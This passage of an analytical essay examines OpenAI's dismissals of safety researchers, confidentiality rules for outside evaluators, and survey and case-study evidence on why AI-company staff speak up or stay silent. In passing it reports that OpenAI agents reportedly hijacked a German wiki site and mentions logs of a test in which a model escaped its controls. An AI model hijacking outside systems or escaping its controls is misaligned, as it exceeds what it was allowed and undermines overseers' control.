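Breach of confidentiality is the hardest ground for dismissal for a researcher to contest. A researcher accused of poor performance can cite old reviews and bonuses, but the employer writes the confidentiality rules and decides which information is sensitive. It can decline to give details in public because they are themselves confidential, and the researcher cannot publish the disputed document to show that it was harmless. Researchers who work with outsiders every day are also likely to have broken some rule, so a company that wants to remove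 one of them may find a violation simply by looking for one.

Under at-will employment, OpenAI does not have to give a reason for the dismissals outside a lawsuit or arbitration. In such a proceeding, it would have to produce evidence and might have to show how it treated comparable breaches. Balesni has called the dismissals "pretextual" and invited the company to put its specific concerns in writing, but he cannot make it reply without a legal claim.

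### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov. According to Silicon UK, the company had investigated internally.

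Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI's model weights and technical secrets were poorly protected from espionage, especially by China. After a major security incident, he sent it to the board, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. Investigators later went through his communications and asked about his loyalty to the company. He had declined to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding the board's resignation.

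The alleged leak was a safety brainstorming document that he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He said he had removed the confidential parts. When he asked what confidential material remained, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028, a timetable he considered public. It also accused him of being unforthcoming because he could not remember who had received the document. By his account, the company told him the security memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning.

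OpenAI dismissed him just before his vesting cliff, when he would have received nearly $1 million in equity. The company offered him the equity if he signed its exit papers, but he refused.

OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure. It disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. Izmailov's dismissal slightly supports OpenAI's account, since he faced the same allegation and no report connects him to a security memo. But if the company did make the remark about the memo, that remark is much better evidence of retaliation than anything the three researchers have published.

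In 2024 the law would probably not have helped Aschenbrenner, because weak security is not necessarily illegal. Today a similar memo could report a breach of SB 53 if the company was not protecting its model weights as its safety framework described. The remark would then be strong evidence that the memo contributed to the dismissal.

### Ryan Beiermeister

Supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act cite the case of Ryan Beiermeister, who led OpenAI's product policy team until the company dismissed her in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She doubted that OpenAI could keep this content away from teenagers, and thought the company's defences against child-exploitation material were too weak.

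She called OpenAI's allegation that she had discriminated against a male colleague "absolutely false". The company said she had made valuable contributions and denied that her dismissal was linked to the issues she had raised.

An employer has to take a discrimination complaint seriously, even if the person accused is an internal critic. The complaint also involves a colleague with his own interests, so there are likely to be witnesses and personnel records that a court could examine. This makes the complaint easier to test than a secret allegation about confidential information.

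SB 53 would probably not have protected her, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover a harmful product for teenagers. Section 1102.5 might have protected her if she reasonably believed that the launch would break a child safety law and told a manager so.

In all three episodes, OpenAI dismissed someone who had raised a safety or security concern, or had worked closely with people outside the company, citing a different reason. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI has a policy of dismissing such people. OpenAI has thousands of employees, many of whom criticise its decisions, and dismissals without a dispute about safety rarely make the news.

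### Testing for a chilling effect

The researchers' most serious claim is that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why".

The share of internal complaints made anonymously would be more informative than the total alone, which might fall because staff are frightened or because the company has fixed its problems. Suppose OpenAI received 40 safety reports in the quarter before the dismissals, 10 of them anonymous, and 36 in the quarter after, 24 of them anonymous. The total would hardly have changed, but the anonymous share would have risen from a quarter to two-thirds. METR could also record whether OpenAI's staff had become slower to answer its questions or had started copying in lawyers.

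No such figures are public. The main evidence comes from three people who had already left and who have an interest in the answer, though they presumably still hear from colleagues. Forlini reported a continuing debate inside OpenAI about the dismissals, which suggests that staff had not gone silent. But the most cautious people would not have joined that debate, so it doesn't reveal much about them.

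The complaint also predates the October dismissals. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what those people could publish. Any attempt to measure the effect of the dismissals would have to account for these earlier concerns.

Some deterrence is legitimate, since OpenAI should want staff to hesitate before sending model designs to a friend at another organisation. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had reason to worry about spying. Aschenbrenner himself complained in a memo that the company's secrets were too easy to steal.

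Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, made the best case for strict rules in his 2024 criticism of the Right to Warn letter. He argued that leaks from frontier companies can be "outright dangerous", however good the motive, and that staff had been free to discuss catastrophic risks in public because they did not break trust by sharing confidential information. The dismissed researchers accept part of this argument. They objected to the article about Astra's design because it made their work on limiting such designs harder, and a leaked technique can spread to competitors who care less about monitoring.

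However, secrecy has drawbacks when the company controls all the information about its failures. Nolan writes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed it only after independent researchers had found out. An evaluator who is allowed to talk only to authorised spokespeople might never learn of a similar incident.

### What a clear rule would contain

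The researchers asked for clear rules but did not draft any. A workable rule for staff who deal with outside evaluators would cover at least these points:

- **People and purpose.** It would name the organisations and individuals approved for each project. Approval for METR to investigate one incident would not cover a conversation with a Redwood researcher about an unreleased model.
- **Information.** It would separate what staff may share freely, such as published results and their own opinions, from what needs approval, such as test logs, and what they may never share, such as model weights.
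- **Approval.** A named person would answer requests in writing by a fixed deadline. A researcher who stayed within the approval could not be disciplined for it later, and changes to the rule would apply only to future conduct.
- **Channels.** It would specify which messaging services staff may use and how long they must keep messages.
- **Accusations.** The company would describe an alleged breach in writing and let the employee respond before deciding. Someone outside her chain of command would review a dismissal, and an accident that she reported promptly would normally bring a lesser penalty.
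- **Reports to authorities.** Nothing in the rule would restrict disclosures that the law protects.

If METR asked its technical contact on a Sunday for logs from a test in which a model escaped its controls, this rule would let him immediately send any logs already approved for the investigation. If the logs also revealed the design of an unreleased model, he would ask the named approver, who might remove that part and release the rest on Monday. If such a rule had existed in August, OpenAI or Korbak could now show whether he had the required approval.

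The rule would also need to protect the evaluator's independence. If a manager must approve every answer, the company can keep embarrassing facts out of the report. Evaluators should be able to interview staff privately about anything within the scope of the investigation, but must protect trade secrets. OpenAI could include this right to private interviews in its contract with METR. METR would then have grounds to object if the company punished someone for answering.

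## What surveys and past cases show about speaking up

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its dismissals have frightened other staff into silence. Surveys of employees and studies of past whistleblowers offer somewhat more evidence on why insiders in general speak up or keep quiet. Very little of that evidence concerns AI companies, and most of what does comes from a group that campaigns for whistleblowers.

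### Asking AI employees

Ganz and Koch report that in AIWI's survey, mentioned earlier, every frontier-company employee who responded was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

The sample size and recruitment method are not publicly known, so a result of 100% is hard to interpret. If AIWI had picked ten employees at random and found none who was confident, as many as 26% of all employees could still have been confident, because ten random picks from such a workforce would include no confident employees about 5% of the time. With 30 respondents, that upper limit falls to about 10%, and with 100 respondents to about 3%.

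Those ceilings apply only to random samples. People who choose to answer a whistleblowing group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, and a larger sample would not correct for that. The question also combines doubt that officials would understand a warning with doubt that they would act on it, and an employee might have only the second. AIWI asked it before SB 53 took effect and before California's attorney general sued OpenAI, so the answers may have changed. The survey is evidence that some insiders distrust the government, but it can't establish what share of them do.

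AIWI has published a few of the comments it received. One employee felt uncomfortable asking about the company's whistleblowing procedures. Another expected an official report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Based on separate interviews, AIWI also claims that many insiders do not know their own reporting channels. At least one former insider said that managers were automatically told when someone attended training on the subject. AIWI gathered these accounts before OpenAI and Anthropic published their current policies.

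In 2026 AIWI was running a more careful survey, developed with Coventry University and open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to AIWI, it covers the concerns people might raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people would use. It includes questions that are trivial for real insiders, to catch impostors. Every question is optional, even the one about the respondent's employer, which protects respondents but will make it harder to tell whether the answers come mostly from one company. No results are publicly known.

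A survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing company, got a more dramatic result in October 2026. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity or vesting.

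The survey's headline is about safety, but the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy. Someone who said nothing while a colleague exaggerated a chatbot's accuracy would count towards the 82%. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than researchers at frontier developers. The survey is weak evidence that money and reputation affect whether people speak up, but it cannot show how often safety researchers stay silent.

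### Thirty past cases

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project and one from Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

They usually spent 90 to 180 minutes per case reading interviews, news reports and any academic sources. They then filled in 58 fields on the whistleblower, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the reports and the apparent motives, and preferred to leave a field blank rather than guess.

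At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, mostly mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also had a grudge. Financial motives played a part in 27% of cases. Half made their first report internally, but at least 83% made their last report to an outside party.

Between 57% and 67% of people who spoke up suffered retaliation, and 20% to 30% were unjustly dismissed. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43% to 57%, though it helped those of 17% to 30%.

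Beri and Baker also recorded what might have held these people back:

| Possible deterrent | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Loss of social standing | 47–77% |
| Fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Legal consequences | 17–60% |
| Harm to the organisation | 7–17% |

The ranges are wide because the information is incomplete. For example, fear of retaliation was present in 13 cases, absent in 5 and unclear in 12, so the true figure could be from 13 to 25 out of 30. The ranges for the top three deterrents overlap too much to rank them, but all three were clearly more common than worry about harming the organisation.

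The finding about moral motives deserves some suspicion, because whistleblowers look better if they acted on principle. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts of each case. They also cite Kesselheim and colleagues' 2010 study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, whose top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though they could receive a share of the money recovered. Those whistleblowers had the same reason to present themselves well, so the agreement between the studies is only modest support.

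### What an AI whistleblower office would need

Beri and Baker use these cases to make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive tips about AI companies. The office should pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty, and penalties should be high enough to cancel out what a company gains by breaking the law. The government should forbid retaliation and offer witness protection to people who receive violent threats. The office should accept anonymous tips and protect the senders' identities from hackers. It should also have enough staff, publicise its work, build trust and advise people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation.

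Only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so the case for payment rests mainly on other research. Experiments have found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, but their results conflict on whether money weakens moral motives. Beri and Baker think AI whistleblowers may need more than the 10% to 30% of penalties that the SEC pays, because some would be giving up very lucrative careers.

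The recommendation on staffing has a clearer basis. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and critics say only 30 to 50 employees sift them, which would be roughly 500 to 830 tips each. An AI office would receive fewer, but a warning about a model's dangerous capabilities might take a specialist weeks to check.

### The people missing from the data

Studying only people who spoke up cannot show what keeps others silent. Suppose 900 employees at each of two companies see something dangerous, and 300 of them fear retaliation at company A, compared with 600 at company B. At each company, ten fearful employees and twenty unafraid ones report the danger. The two groups of reporters look the same, even though fearful employees were as likely as unafraid ones to report at company A and only a quarter as likely at company B.

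A third of the whistleblowers at each company were afraid, so the two groups look identical. At company A, one in thirty employees reported whether or not they were afraid, so fear made no difference. At company B, one in sixty fearful employees reported, compared with one in fifteen of the others, so fearful employees were only a quarter as likely to report. Researchers can find this difference only if they also ask employees who didn't report.

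Beri and Baker acknowledge the problem. They collected some information on colleagues who had stayed silent and used it when judging motives, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish.

The sample also contains only successful and well-known cases. If a manager fixes a fault the day after an engineer mentions it, the engineer won't appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. That probably makes retaliation look more common than it is. But such lists also leave out people who gave up after their employer punished their first complaint, which has the opposite effect.

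Fame probably distorts the figures on anonymity too. Only 13% of the 30 whistleblowers sought it, whereas AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 16 anonymous disclosures about AI safety between March 2025 and February 2026, more than all the named cases AIWI had documented over nearly a decade. AIWI's count is generous, since one of the 16 cases comes from a reporter's more than 250 interviews, some of them with named people, and another relied partly on Pentagon officials. Even so, AI insiders seem to use anonymity much more than the older cases suggest.

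Employees have reason to be careful about speaking up. AIWI's list includes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team gave a special version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, emails and documents. According to the report, the team then gave it news articles to identify employees who had seen the leaked information.

A survey of a whole workforce avoids the worst of this bias because it includes witnesses who said nothing. Safecall, which sells whistleblowing services, commissioned a survey of 2,008 British workers in September 2025. According to HRreview's *Reporting gap leaves UK workplaces exposed to unresolved misconduct, research shows*, 41% had seen unfair treatment at work and 23% had reported it. If both figures are shares of all workers, a little over half of the witnesses spoke up. Safecall benefits from finding a problem, but a similar survey would be a better way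 to study AI companies than another collection of famous cases.

### Whom people tell first

The SEC's records cover many more whistleblowers than Beri and Baker's sample. AIWI cites the SEC's 2021 report to Congress, which found that three-quarters of the people who received awards had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation. They therefore took their first step before they had the Dodd-Frank Act's protection from retaliation.

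The SEC made awards to 47 people in the 2024 financial year, all of whom had provided information that led to a substantial penalty. This group leaves out employees who didn't go to the SEC because their managers fixed the problem or because they gave up after complaining once. The figure for award recipients is good evidence that successful whistleblowers usually try their employer first, but it doesn't measure how often internal complaints succeed.

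Outside reviewers could in principle hear from people who would never file a formal report. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines why employees might withhold information from such reviewers. Research in other fields suggests that people stay silent because they fear punishment by managers or colleagues, doubt that anything will change, want to protect their pay, or follow an unspoken agreement to keep quiet. Employees with confidentiality agreements may also worry about breaking them.

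None of that research took place inside an AI company. Some of the evidence also points the other way, since employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. Homewood and colleagues recommend private, anonymous interviews and a clear explanation of what staff may share.

### Four explanations for silence

The 30 cases give good reason to think that fear of retaliation is common, and retaliation often costs people their income. But Beri and Baker did not separately record the pay or shares each person stood to lose. The only figure on equity at AI companies is Movchan's 40%, which is weak evidence. One former OpenAI employee, quoted earlier, said that financial penalties had never affected any of their decisions.

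Equity could also keep people quiet without any threat. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups behaved dishonestly when their members shared the reward, and suggest that a model release or a rising share price could have a similar effect. That is plausible at companies that pay employees so much in shares, but nobody has measured it.

*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a paper AIWI co-wrote under an earlier name, argued that patchy laws discourage AI staff from reporting because they are unsure whether they are protected. Sayidali and colleagues add that when a dismissed employee cannot prove retaliation, everyone still at the company notices. Both are reasonable arguments rather than measured findings.

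Whether clearer law would make more employees speak up is still a guess. Legal consequences were a deterrent in 17% to 60% of cases, but a fifth of the sample came from intelligence work, where people risk prosecution, and fear of prison is different from uncertainty about section 1102.5. AIWI's interviews do suggest that many employees don't know their own company's rules, and such people are unlikely to have studied a statute.

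**Doubt that anyone will act** has the best support of the four. It appears in AIWI's survey, in at least 40% of the past cases and in the research on outside reviewers. These sources have different flaws, so they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

The evidence does not show how much this doubt keeps people from speaking up. AIWI's question was about government, and an employee who expects nothing from officials may still trust her manager. The doubt may also sometimes be excessive. In one case AIWI documented, an insider's reports to American regulators contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. But AIWI chose its cases partly to show that speaking up can work, so they cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

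Loyalty to colleagues and loyalty to a mission should be considered separately. Between 47% and 77% of the past whistleblowers risked losing social standing, which suggests that other people's disapproval matters. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes research in which workplace culture kept engineers from acting on risks they recognised. The researchers plan a larger survey to test this.

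There is almost no evidence on how loyalty to a mission affects speaking up. Few of the 30 whistleblowers worried about harming the organisation, but this could be because such loyalty seldom matters or because loyal people stayed silent and never entered the sample. Few of the organisations would have recruited staff by promising to protect humanity. The SEC's figure fits Albert Hirschman's theory that loyal members complain internally before they leave, but people may also tell their manager first just because that is easiest.

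### What companies could publish

AI companies could settle much of this with information they already have or could easily collect. AIWI wants them to publish the number of reports, their outcomes, how satisfied the people who made them were, and the results of anonymous surveys on whether staff know about and trust the system. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% already published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

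A low number of internal reports is not necessarily a good sign. AIWI cites a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American listed companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines.

A survey of all staff would be more useful. An independent organisation could ask them whether they had a serious safety concern in the past year, whether they raised it and with whom, and, if they said nothing, why. If 200 people had concerns and 120 stayed silent, the reasons those 120 gave would be better evidence than anything now available.

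Companies could also test the explanations separately:

- **Money:** compare how often people with similar jobs raise concerns shortly before and shortly after a large block of shares vests.
- **Law:** give a randomly chosen half of the staff a plain briefing on their legal rights, then ask both halves how they would handle a hypothetical danger.
- **Doubt:** publish what happened to past reports in some departments before others, and see whether more people there come forward.
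- **Loyalty:** ask those who stayed silent whether they were protecting colleagues, the company or its mission.

Small numbers would make some results easy to trace to individuals, so the organisation running the survey might have to combine several companies' answers or publish only ranges. It would also need the companies to cooperate, and they might not. Transformer reported that an AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked the company's employees whether they would support internal whistleblowing channels.
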